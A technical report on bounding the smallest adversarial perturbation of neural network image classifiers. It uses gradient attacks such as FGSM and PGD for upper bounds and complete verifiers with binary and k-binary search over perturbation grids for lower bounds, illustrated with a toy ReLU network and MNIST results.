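# Estimating the Smallest Adversarial Perturbation for Individual Inputs: Attacks and Complete Verification

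## What is being estimated, and what counts as a bound

The adversarial robustness of a classifier is its ability to keep giving the same answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to an input. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which use layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input such as an image into an answer such as "this is a 7". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a well-trained image network give the wrong answer. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

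For a given network and input, changes up to a certain size never alter the network's answer, but some changes just above that size do. Finding this limit exactly can take a great deal of computing, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it. They get upper bounds from attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples, and lower bounds from verifiers, which try to prove that none exist within a given size.

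### The threshold for a single input

For an input x, a classifier with m classes computes class scores f₁(x), …, fₘ(x) and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be the input under study and c its predicted class. The score margin g(x) is the score of class c at x minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier predicts c when g(x) is positive and another class when g(x) is negative.

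The default measure of a perturbation's size is the l∞ norm, the largest change made to any single input value. The inputs within size ε of x₀ form the l∞ ball, which is a box. Each pixel can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others, and changing every pixel by ε gives the same norm as changing only one by ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, keep only the part of the box that contains valid inputs. Without this restriction, the box can include "adversarial examples" that are not valid images. With ε = 0.05, for example, a pixel at 0.02 can rise to 0.07 but can fall only to 0.

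The critical ε, written ε*, is the largest ε for which g(x) ≥ 0 at every valid x in the box of size ε. The minimum adversarial distortion is the smallest distance from x₀ to a valid x with g(x) < 0. Both mark the same threshold, ε* as the upper limit of the box sizes that contain no adversarial example and the minimum distortion as the lower limit of those that do. There is only one threshold because a larger box contains every smaller one, so once a box contains an adversarial example, every larger box does too.

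The only difference is at the boundary point. If a tie between two classes counts as "unchanged", a largest safe size exists but a smallest adversarial example does not, because adversarial examples can get arbitrarily close to the boundary without reaching it. If a tie counts as "changed", the reverse is true. Tjeng and colleagues define an adversarial example with a strict inequality, while Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Robustness verification of ReLU networks via quadratic programming*, count a tie as a crossing. The choice changes the threshold only in the unusual case where the margin reaches zero without changing sign.

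This number has several names in the literature. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use "critical ε" and list "adversarial radius", "adversarial result" and "maximum perturbation bound" as synonyms from earlier papers. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call it the "decision boundary distance", and Kuvshinov and Günnemann call it the "distance to the decision boundary". The definitions also differ in two ways. Some fix a target class, which gives a value at least as large as ε*, because the nearest adversarial example may belong to another class. Some compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the true label instead of the original prediction. These two versions agree for inputs that the network classifies correctly, which are the only inputs Bosman and colleagues consider.

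### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy network makes these definitions concrete. It has one input x, the starting point is x = 0, every real number is a valid input, and the score margin is

g(x) = 1 − 2x − 8·ReLU(−x − 0.1).

ReLU(z), the usual non-linear unit in networks of this kind, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is called "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. When x > −0.1, the unit is off and the margin is 1 − 2x, which reaches 0 at x = 0.5. When x < −0.1, the unit is on and the margin is 1.8 + 6x, which reaches 0 at x = −0.3. The nearer crossing is at −0.3, so ε* = 0.3.

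The network is deliberately designed so that following the slope of the margin downward from the starting point, x = 0, leads away from the nearest boundary. The margin falls as x increases from 0. As x decreases from 0, the margin first rises, to 1.2 at x = −0.1, and then drops steeply.

### Why one value per input

The usual summary of a network's robustness is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation up to one fixed ε. Measuring it takes one query per input, where a query is the question "can a perturbation of at most this size change the class of this input?" A made-up example with two networks and five inputs shows the drawback of using only one query per input. Both networks classify all five inputs correctly without perturbation.

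| | ε* for the five inputs | Robust accuracy at 0.05 | at 0.10 | at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.09, 0.09, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Network B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The two networks have the same robust accuracy at ε = 0.10, but A is more robust at 0.05 and B at 0.15. All of A's inputs fail at about the same perturbation size, whereas B has two inputs that very small perturbations can break and three that are hard to break. The per-input values give the robust accuracy at every ε (the fraction of inputs whose ε* is at least that large), but the robust accuracy at a single ε does not determine the per-input values. The mean ε*, 0.104 for A and 0.156 for B, also hides B's two fragile inputs.

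Bosman and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a domain expert must choose a fixed ε before the evaluation and may not know what level of perturbation is acceptable.

ε* has a blind spot of its own, since it registers the nearest adversarial example and ignores how many others there are. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, therefore propose measuring adversarial density, the fraction of the surrounding inputs that are adversarial. In the toy network adversarial inputs fill about 1.6% of the interval within 0.31 of the start, but a third of the interval within 0.6. Density matters for defences such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Baluta and colleagues show that the better of two networks for that purpose can be the one with the smaller minimum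 distortion. They also grant the obvious reply, that an adversary goes for the weakest point, and against a deliberate adversary ε* remains the right quantity.

### What counts as a bound

If the network puts a valid input in a different class, that input's distance from x₀ is an upper bound on ε*, because any box that large contains it. The bound holds however the input was found, and checking it takes one run of the network. In the toy network, x = 0.52 has a margin of −0.04, so ε* is below 0.52. The point x = −0.35 has a margin of −0.3 and improves the bound to 0.35. Both bounds are correct, but 0.52 is very loose, and a loose upper bound makes the network look more robust than it is.

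A lower bound is a claim about every point in the box, so it requires a proof, however many harmless points have been found. For the toy network at ε = 0.25, the proof has two cases. With the ReLU off, x lies between −0.1 and 0.25 and the margin is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the ReLU on, x lies between −0.25 and −0.1 and the margin is at least 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. The two cases cover the whole box, so ε* is at least 0.25. The gap for an input is its upper bound minus its lower bound, which here is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10.

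*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formal definitions of both bounds. The printed definition of the upper bound has a reversed inequality. It requires an adversarial example whose size is at least the bound, but the size should be at most the bound.

A heuristic attack that finds no adversarial example gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on ε*. Take the toy network at ε = 0.4 and a search that starts at 0 and moves in the direction that reduces the margin. It moves right, stops at the edge of the box at x = 0.4 with a margin of 0.2, and reports failure, even though x = −0.35 is adversarial and also inside the box. Reading this failure as "robust up to 0.4" would overstate ε* by a third. Marro and Lombardi distinguish heuristic attacks from exact ones, which succeed whenever an adversarial example exists. The failure of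 an exact attack therefore proves that the box contains no adversarial example, which is what a verifier is meant to establish. Nearly all practical attacks are heuristic, and Tjeng and colleagues point to a series of defences that looked successful under heuristic attacks until someone devised a better attack.

A subtler mistake is to estimate a lower bound and then treat the estimate as proved. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, a margin that starts at g(x₀) cannot reach zero before distance g(x₀)/L. The toy network's steepest slope is 6 and its initial margin is 1, so ε* is at least 1/6, or about 0.17. This lower bound is valid but weak. L is hard to compute for large networks, so Weng and colleagues proposed the CLEVER score, which estimates L statistically from slopes at randomly sampled points. If all the samples in the toy network landed to the right of −0.1,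 they would all have a slope of 2, and the estimated lower bound would be 0.5, well above the true ε* of 0.3.

Goodfellow (2018) concluded in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He put a staircase function in front of a network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The network behaves almost as before, but its output is now flat nearly everywhere, so the slope at randomly sampled points is zero, and the CLEVER score wrongly implies extreme robustness.

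Proofs of robustness come from two kinds of verifier. A complete verifier, given enough time and memory, either proves the query robust or returns an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier is faster and its proofs are just as valid, but it may end without an answer. The toy network shows how this can happen. A crude lower bound on the margin takes the worst case of each term separately. The term −2x is never below −2ε, and for ε above 0.1 the ReLU term is never below −8(ε − 0.1), so the margin is at least 1.8 − 10ε. This proves robustness up to ε = 0.18. At ε = 0.25 the bound is −0.7, which doesn't settle whether the network is robust, although the case-by-case proof showed that it is. The bound is loose because the two worst cases occur at opposite ends of the box, so no single x produces both.

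Incomplete methods can do much better than this. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) obtained certified lower bounds on small networks within a factor of two to three of the exact values. Their method was more than 10,000 times faster than *Reluplex*, the complete verifier built by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017).

Complete and incomplete verifiers differ less in practice than by definition, because users set time limits. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can resolve more of them with a longer limit.

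| Outcome of a query at size ε | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Attack or verifier returns a valid, misclassified input | Upper bound: the distance of that input from x₀ |
| Heuristic attack finds nothing | Nothing |
| Complete or incomplete verifier proves robustness | Lower bound: ε* is at least ε |
| Incomplete verifier ends without a proof | Nothing |
| Complete verifier times out, runs out of memory or crashes | Nothing (an unresolved query) |

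### How hard the exact answer is

People settle for bounds because the exact question is computationally hard. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly (in time polynomial in the size of the problem). The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

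Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true/false variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three entries, which are variables or their negations, and is satisfied if at least one entry is true. If true is 1 and false is 0, then 1 − x negates x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. These outputs sum to n over n clauses exactly when every clause is satisfied. A program that could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

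The result stands, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a component that forces each one to be 0 or 1, at least approximately. The original component did not exclude any other values. Sälzer and Lange's replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The original proof also used the adversarial input as the evidence for a "yes" without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. They used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming solves the remaining problem in polynomial time. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with just one layer.

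These proofs concern general linear conditions on inputs and outputs, but Marro and Lombardi extended the result to adversarial examples. They showed that for a ReLU classifier whose inputs have a fixed number of bits, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε in the l∞ norm is NP-complete. Deciding whether the input is robust, meaning that no such example exists, is therefore coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. These results match the asymmetry between the two bounds. An adversarial example is short and can be confirmed by running the network once, but no known type of short proof covers every robust input, and none exists if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect.

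Several escape routes turn out to be closed, at least in the worst case:

- Approximation does not help in general. Weng and colleagues, in the paper on certified bounds, proved that unless P = NP no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum, n being the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons ln n is about 9. Their proof covers only the l₁ norm, which adds up the changes to all input values.
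- Having few inputs does not help enough. A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer divides its input space into up to roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and is linear on each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.
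- Computer arithmetic can make matters worse. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found that with finite-width arithmetic and conditions on individual bits, verification is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it to be strictly larger.

All of these theorems are about the worst case: under their assumptions, no algorithm is fast on every network and every input. The theorems do not establish what fraction of inputs is hard, or that the problem is hard for a particular trained network and photograph. Marro and Lombardi state that they chose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely such networks are to arise, and they leave the average case open.

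The hard cases for exact verification do not all depend on exactly tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) analysed mathematically what happens when an adversary chooses a network with one hidden layer and random noise, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), is then added to every weight and bias. In his construction, the gap between safe and unsafe networks grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, so the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every such noisy network. However, the adversary still picks the starting network, and Soltanalian disclaims any conclusion about typical trained networks.

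The number of unstable ReLUs, the units that can be either on or off somewhere within the box, is a better guide to the difficulty of a real query than the theorems are. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the box is linear there and needs no case split. With k unstable units there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, and by Sälzer and Lange's argument, the problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Katz and colleagues worked with aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each. These allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns in principle, about 10⁹⁰, but Katz and colleagues still proved several properties because many of the units never needed splitting. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of the units were stable.

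The count depends on the query's size as well as the network, because a larger box gives every unit a wider range of inputs. The toy network's single ReLU is off throughout the box for ε up to 0.1, so one linear calculation settles any query in that range. Above 0.1, the ReLU is unstable and the proof needs its second case.

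## Choosing a grid of perturbation sizes and searching it

Each query to a complete verifier tests one perturbation size, so locating ε* for an input takes a series of queries at sizes chosen from a grid. If the verifier proves robustness at one grid value and finds an adversarial example at the next, ε* lies between the two and is known to within one grid step.

The search and the verifier can be separate programs. VERONA, the software package that Bosman and colleagues released with their study, calls every verifier through the same function. According to VERONA's *How to guides*, this function takes an input and an ε and returns SAT (an adversarial example exists), UNSAT (none exists) or ERR. Any verifier that can return results in this form will work with the search methods below.

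### The range

For MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Bosman and colleagues used 200 perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. They took the bottom of the range from earlier work and set the top high enough for every image to have an adversarial example within the range.

Setting the smallest grid value too high does little harm. If it is 0.001, an input with ε* below 0.001 still gets a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.001. Setting the largest value too low is worse, because an input that is robust at every grid value gets no upper bound. Raising the maximum adds few queries, since doubling the range adds only one to a binary search. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a natural maximum for the grid is 0.5. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so at ε = 0.5 the box around every image contains the same uniform grey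 image. Every input that the network classifies differently from that grey image therefore has an ε* of at most 0.5.

A search can also start without an upper limit on ε. The search in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts with the range from 0 to 0.01, extends it upwards while the proofs succeed, and then halves the last range a fixed number of times. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) doubles ε until a proof fails within the time limit and then starts halving. For an input with ε* = 0.0487 and a first query at 0.01, doubling gives queries at 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and five halvings then narrow the interval [0.04, 0.08] to a width of 0.00125. This takes nine queries in total, compared with eight on the MNIST grid.

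### The step

An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If only 8-bit images count as valid inputs, every perturbation size is a whole multiple of 1/255 and a finer grid adds nothing. But verifiers usually treat pixels as real numbers, so an adversarial example can lie between two levels and stop being adversarial when rounded to 8-bit values. The ε* for real-valued pixels can therefore be smaller than the ε* for 8-bit images, but never larger. A proof at 3/255 over real-valued pixels also covers every 8-bit image within three levels of the input.

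Bosman and colleagues used steps of 1/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) because, for these datasets, they were interested only in whole-number differences in pixel value on the 0–255 scale. Their step for MNIST was 0.002, about half that size.

The step size can also be judged relative to ε*. A step of 0.002 gives an uncertainty of 1% for an input with ε* = 0.2, but 20% for an input with ε* = 0.01, whose bounds on the same grid are 0.009 and 0.011. Across the 12 MNIST networks in the main experiment, the mean lower bound on training images ranged from 0.030 to 0.073, and the step is tolerable for values of that size. But in four of the networks, the least robust training image had a lower bound of 0.001. At best, its ε* is known to lie between 0.001 and 0.003, which differ by a factor of three.

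On CIFAR-10, even a step of one brightness level was coarse. For resnet_4b, a conventionally trained network, the mean lower bound on test images was 0.000 to three decimals, and the mean gap was 0.004, which is one step. For nearly every image the verifier could resolve, the grid established only that ε* is below 1/255.

It also helps to include in the grid any size at which people will want to know robust accuracy. Earlier MNIST studies often used 0.012, which falls between the grid values 0.011 and 0.013. An image whose bounds are 0.011 and 0.013 is undecided at 0.012, however good the verifier is.

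### Even or logarithmic spacing

Even spacing keeps the absolute uncertainty constant, while logarithmic spacing, where each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, keeps the relative uncertainty constant. A logarithmic grid of 200 values over the same range would have a spacing of about 3%, so the step would be 0.0003 at ε = 0.01 and 0.006 at ε = 0.2. The two grids would have the same step size at about ε = 0.066. If a spacing of 10% is good enough, 64 values cover the range from 0.001 to 0.405, and a binary search needs at most seven queries.

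The MNIST results support logarithmic spacing. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found the measured values consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of ε* follows a bell curve. The even grid also places half of its values above 0.2, although no network had a mean above 0.073. These values add few queries, however, because a single query at 0.199 usually rules out the whole upper half.

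Even spacing makes more sense when only 8-bit images are allowed. Below about 0.13, the 3% grid has steps smaller than 1/255, so it would use queries on differences too small for 8-bit images to represent. Logarithmic spacing is the better default for real-valued inputs, or for a set of inputs whose ε* values differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The time limit

Halving the step adds only one query per input, but that query requires a lot of computation because it is closer to ε* than the others. Bosman and colleagues found that time-outs and memory errors cluster around the threshold, so a step much smaller than the range in which the verifier times out is wasted effort. People who build test sets for verifiers use this clustering to find hard problems. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* used its search to find challenging instances, and *Efficient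 Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) ran a similar search between 0 and 16/255 to choose a perturbation size for each image in a set of 690 problems.

Bosman and colleagues allowed one hour per query, so an input with eight queries could take eight hours, plus time for any extra queries that time-outs cause. But less than 1% of the queries in their plain binary search on MNIST timed out, and the average input took 2.8 hours of CPU time (processor time summed over all cores).

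A sensible way to set the time limit is to run a few inputs first and see where the unresolved queries fall. If they lie between the final bounds, a longer limit may tighten those bounds. If there are hardly any, a shorter limit might work as well and will reduce the time spent on the slowest inputs.

### Binary search with exact answers

Exact answers are monotone in ε because a larger box contains every smaller one. Going up the grid, the correct answers are therefore "robust" up to some value and "adversarial example exists" from there on, with a single switch between them. Binary search finds the switch by querying the middle of the remaining values and discarding the half that the answer settles. (The failures of a heuristic attack prove nothing, so they do not justify discarding anything.)

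A search over a grid of 200 values has 201 possible outcomes, because ε* can lie below the lowest value, between two neighbours or above the highest. Seven yes/no answers can distinguish only 2⁷ = 128 outcomes and eight can distinguish 256, so the search needs up to eight queries. The queries for an input with ε* = 0.0487 are as follows.

| Query | Answer | Bounds on ε* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
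| 0.199 | adversarial example | 0 to 0.199 |
| 0.099 | adversarial example | 0 to 0.099 |
| 0.049 | adversarial example | 0 to 0.049 |
| 0.023 | robust | 0.023 to 0.049 |
| 0.035 | robust | 0.035 to 0.049 |
| 0.041 | robust | 0.041 to 0.049 |
| 0.045 | robust | 0.045 to 0.049 |
| 0.047 | robust | 0.047 to 0.049 |

No grid value remains between 0.047 and 0.049, so the search stops. Bosman and colleagues record the lower end, 0.047, as their estimate of ε*, which is a slight underestimate. If the true values are spread evenly within each step, the estimates are too low by 0.001 on average, which is half a step.

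Measuring how far each returned adversarial example is from the original input can sometimes shorten the search. If the first query, at 0.199, returned an example at a distance of 0.062, the upper bound would drop to 0.062 and the query at 0.099 would be unnecessary.

### When a query gets no answer

Suppose the last query in the table, at 0.047, times out. The bounds stay at 0.045 and 0.049. Both are still correct, but the gap between them is 0.004 instead of 0.002.

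An early time-out increases the number of queries. Suppose that the third query, at 0.049, times out instead. The bounds are then 0 and 0.099, and the threshold could lie on either side of 0.049, so the search has to try both. Below 0.049, it queries 0.023, 0.035, 0.041, 0.045 and 0.047, and the verifier proves robustness at all five. It then queries 0.073, 0.061, 0.055 and 0.051 and gets an adversarial example each time. The search ends with an interval from 0.047 to 0.051 after 12 queries instead of eight. If every query from 0.043 to 0.055 timed out, the best possible bounds would be 0.041 and 0.057, eight steps apart.

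Other time-outs are harmless. If the query at 0.035 gets no answer but the verifier later proves robustness at 0.041, that proof covers 0.035 as well. Bosman and colleagues therefore separately count inputs with an unresolved query between their final bounds, and call these cases critical terminations. In their main MNIST runs, this happened for 61 of 2,301 network-image pairs.

The bounds stay valid only if the search treats an unresolved query as giving no information. Suppose the query at 0.023 times out and the program records it as "adversarial example exists". The search then moves down and ends with a lower bound of 0.021 and an upper bound of 0.023. The lower bound is correct but less than half of what the verifier could have proved, and the upper bound is false, since ε* is 0.0487. Recording the time-out as "robust" is more dangerous, because it can produce a false lower bound and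 therefore an unproved claim of safety.

The two searches that start without an upper limit do move to a smaller size after any failed proof. This suits their purpose, which is to find the largest size at which a particular verifier can prove robustness. But the upper value they end with depends on the verifier and is not an upper bound on ε*. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* notes that different solution methods can make its search try different sequences of ε.

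### Running several queries at once

Plain binary search has to wait for each answer before it can choose the next query, and a hard query can hold everything up for an hour. Bosman and colleagues therefore used k-binary search, which runs k queries on the same input in parallel:

1. Choose k grid values that divide the remaining values into k + 1 equal parts, and start a query at each.
2. When the verifier proves robustness at some value, raise the lower bound to that value and cancel all running queries below it.
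3. When the verifier finds an adversarial example at some value, reduce the upper bound to that value and cancel all running queries above it.
4. When a query ends without an answer, leave both bounds alone and do not use that value again.
5. Start new queries in the remaining range as processors become free, and stop when no untried value is left between the bounds.

With k = 2 and ε* = 0.0487, the first two queries are at 0.133 and 0.267. An adversarial example at 0.133 also settles 0.267, so the search cancels that query. The next pair is 0.043 and 0.089. If the proof at 0.043 arrives while 0.089 is still running, the search immediately starts a query at 0.065, halfway between them. If that query returns an adversarial example first, the query at 0.089 is redundant.

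Some of this work will be wasted, because the search chooses queries before it has the answers that would have ruled them out. *Delayed Binary Search, or Playing Twenty Questions with a Procrastinator* (2002) studies this trade-off in the abstract and gives matching upper and lower bounds on the number of queries for every constant delay.

The simplest case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that each answer arrives only after the next query has started, and let N(t) be the largest number of outcomes that t queries can distinguish. The first query divides the outcomes into two parts. The second query starts before the first answer is in, so it has to gamble on one of the parts. If ε* is in that part, t − 1 useful queries remain, counting the second. If ε* is in the other part, the second query is wasted and t − 2 remain. Hence

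N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2), with N(0) = 1 and N(1) = 2.

These are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. N(10) is 144 and N(11) is 233, so a grid with 201 outcomes needs 11 queries. The best first query divides the outcomes in a ratio of about 62 to 38, and the second query goes in the larger part. Halving the outcomes would leave too few in the part where the second query goes. IPSC's *Solution to Problem D* (2004), written for a programming contest, describes a simpler alternative, which uses every second query for an ordinary binary search and ignores the rest. Eight halvings would then take 15 queries.

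Real queries vary enormously in running time, and some never get an answer. Bosman and colleagues used equal parts in their search, but they calculated the theoretical maximum number of queries from a formula by Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro. They say this formula allows for at most one missing answer. The formula gives 8 queries for k = 1, 11 for k = 2 and 17 for k = 4, and it does not cover k = 8 or k = 16.

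### How k-binary search performed on 12 MNIST networks

Bosman and colleagues compared values of k on 12 conventionally trained networks and the first 100 MNIST training images. After excluding the images that each network misclassified, they had 1,147 network-image pairs, here called inputs. They used the verifier BaB, a branch-and-bound program that repeatedly splits a query into easier cases until it can settle each one. Each query ran on one processor core with a limit of one hour of CPU time. The times below are averages per input, and wall-clock time is the time from start to finish.

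| k | Theoretical maximum of queries | Mean queries | Most queries for one input | CPU time (hours) | Wall-clock time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.68 | 74 | 2.82 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 11 | 11.78 | 19 | 3.54 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 17 | 18.33 | 31 | 5.44 | 1.55 |
| 8 | – | 28.51 | 54 | 7.57 | 1.23 |
| 16 | – | 22.46 | 54 | 4.35 | 1.63 |

All five values of k led to the same estimates of ε*, so the choice affected only the cost.

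The mean exceeds the theoretical maximum because the runs break the theory's assumptions. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to missing answers, which averaged 1.68 per input over all values of k. Their totals show how queries ended for each k.

| k | Total queries | Timed out | Ran out of memory | Cancelled as redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,547 | 119 | 5,643 | 206 |
| 2 | 13,516 | 191 | 131 | 1,961 |
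| 4 | 21,025 | 1,228 | 140 | 6,499 |
| 8 | 32,646 | 1,677 | 86 | 15,949 |
| 16 | 25,761 | 217 | 205 | 12,398 |

For k = 1, missing answers clearly explain why the number of queries exceeds the theoretical maximum of 8. That maximum assumes that every query returns an answer, but 39% of the queries, almost five per input, ran out of memory. Without the time-outs, memory errors and cancellations, about 7.5 queries per input remain, which is below the maximum. Missing answers are much rarer for k = 2 and k = 4, at 0.3 and 1.2 per input, but they can still account for much of the excess because a single time-out can lead to several extra queries, as in the example at 0.049. Splitting into equal parts probably contributes too, because the theoretical maximum assumes the best possible choice of queries.

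Running more queries in parallel shortened the search at first, but the gain was small for the extra computation. Going from one query at a time to eight cut wall-clock time by 55% but multiplied CPU time by 2.7, and the search cancelled almost half of the queries it started. This is partly because the number of rounds falls slowly as k, the number of parallel queries, grows. If all k answers arrived together, a grid with 201 outcomes would take 8 rounds for k = 1, 5 for k = 2, 4 for k = 4, 3 for k = 8 and 2 for k = 16, so the first doubling saves three rounds and each later one saves only one. Parallel search also cannot speed up any single query, and to close the interval it needs an answer on each side of ε*, where queries are slowest.

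That explains why the gains shrink, but not why k = 16 was slower than k = 8. Bosman and colleagues attribute the reversal to memory, since each query gets less memory as k grows. This is plausible but doesn't fit all of their numbers. Memory errors did more than double between k = 8 and k = 16, but they still affected under 1% of queries. By far the most errors, 5,643, occurred at k = 1, where each query should have had the most memory. Bosman and colleagues don't explain these errors, which also make the comparison between k = 1 and k = 2 less reliable, because plain binary search might have looked better without them.

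For a large set of inputs, the aim should be to finish more inputs per hour, not to minimise the wall-clock time per input. A machine with 32 cores can run plain binary search on 32 inputs at once or 8-binary search on four. At the average times in the table, plain binary search finishes about 12 inputs an hour and 8-binary search about three. Parallel queries on the same input are useful when someone is waiting for that input's result, or when there are more cores than inputs.

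k-binary search has not yet worked on graphics processors (GPUs), which the faster verifiers need. In *Enabling k-binary search for GPU-use*, an entry in VERONA's public issue tracker, AWbosman reports that cancelling queries on other GPU nodes caused delays and bugs that the team could not fix. VERONA does not currently include the method. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Bosman and colleagues went back to plain binary search, which needs at most seven queries on a grid of 102 values if the verifier answers every query.

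## Upper bounds from attacks with a fixed perturbation size

A fixed-size attack takes a perturbation size ε from the user and searches the box of that size around x₀ for a misclassified input. It gives an upper bound on ε* only if it succeeds. Such attacks usually need much less computation than complete verification, so people run them at many sizes and on many inputs.

### FGSM and PGD

Most of these attacks need the network's weights because they follow gradients. The gradient of a function at a point lists its slope with respect to each input value. The attacker chooses a loss L(x), which rises as the correct class's score falls relative to the others, and searches the box for a point where L is high.

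The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes a single step:

x = clip(x₀ + ε · sign(∇L(x₀)))

Here sign replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, and clip sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

The sign comes from the l∞ norm, which lets each input value change by up to ε regardless of the others. Near x₀, changing input value i by δᵢ changes the loss by about δᵢ times the slope for that value. The best choice is therefore to change every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, however small its slope. The total increase is about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even a small ε can raise the loss a lot.

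If the margin were linear throughout the box, FGSM would find the worst point in it and its failures would be proofs. Real networks bend, and the slope at x₀ can be a poor guide to what happens at the edge of the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) sets out the two rules side by side. In this report's notation, the rule for PGD is

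xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns a point that has left the box to the nearest point inside it. Under the l∞ norm the projection is trivial. Pixel i must stay between max(0, x₀ᵢ − ε) and min(1, x₀ᵢ + ε), and any pixel outside those limits goes to the nearer one. PGD can start at x₀ or at a random point in the box, and running it again from a new random point is called a restart. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as much more effective than FGSM, especially against networks whose training aimed at robustness.

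In a grid search, a step size α that suits one ε can be useless at another. In Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, the iterative version of FGSM defaults to ε = 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 10 steps. Starting from x₀, no pixel can then move further than 20/255, or about 0.078. On the MNIST grid, which runs up to 0.399, every query above 0.078 would repeat the same search and return the same answer. At ε = 1/255, the default step is twice ε, so every pixel that moves jumps straight to an edge of the box. Making α a fixed fraction of ε, such as ε/4, avoids both problems.

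### The attack on the toy network

The toy network from the first section has the margin g(x) = 1 − 2x − 8·ReLU(−x − 0.1), and the smallest adversarial perturbation from the starting point x₀ = 0 has size ε* = 0.3. With two classes, all the usual losses rise when the margin falls, so the choice of loss makes no difference.

PGD from x₀ behaves like the slope-following search in that section. At ε = 0.4 it moves right and stops at the edge of the box, x = 0.4, because the projection undoes any further step. FGSM reaches the same point in one step. Both attacks move right at every ε, and the margin on that side reaches zero at 0.5, so they succeed only for ε above 0.5. The best upper bound they can give is about 0.5, two-thirds higher than the true minimum.

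Random starts help the attack find the nearer boundary. Moving left from any point below −0.1 lowers the margin, so a start there leads to that boundary. From −0.25, for example, one step of 0.1 reaches −0.35, which is misclassified. At ε = 0.4, the region from −0.4 to −0.1 is 0.3 wide and the whole box is 0.8 wide, so a uniform random start leads to the nearer boundary with probability 0.375. Ten independent restarts all fail with probability 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.009.

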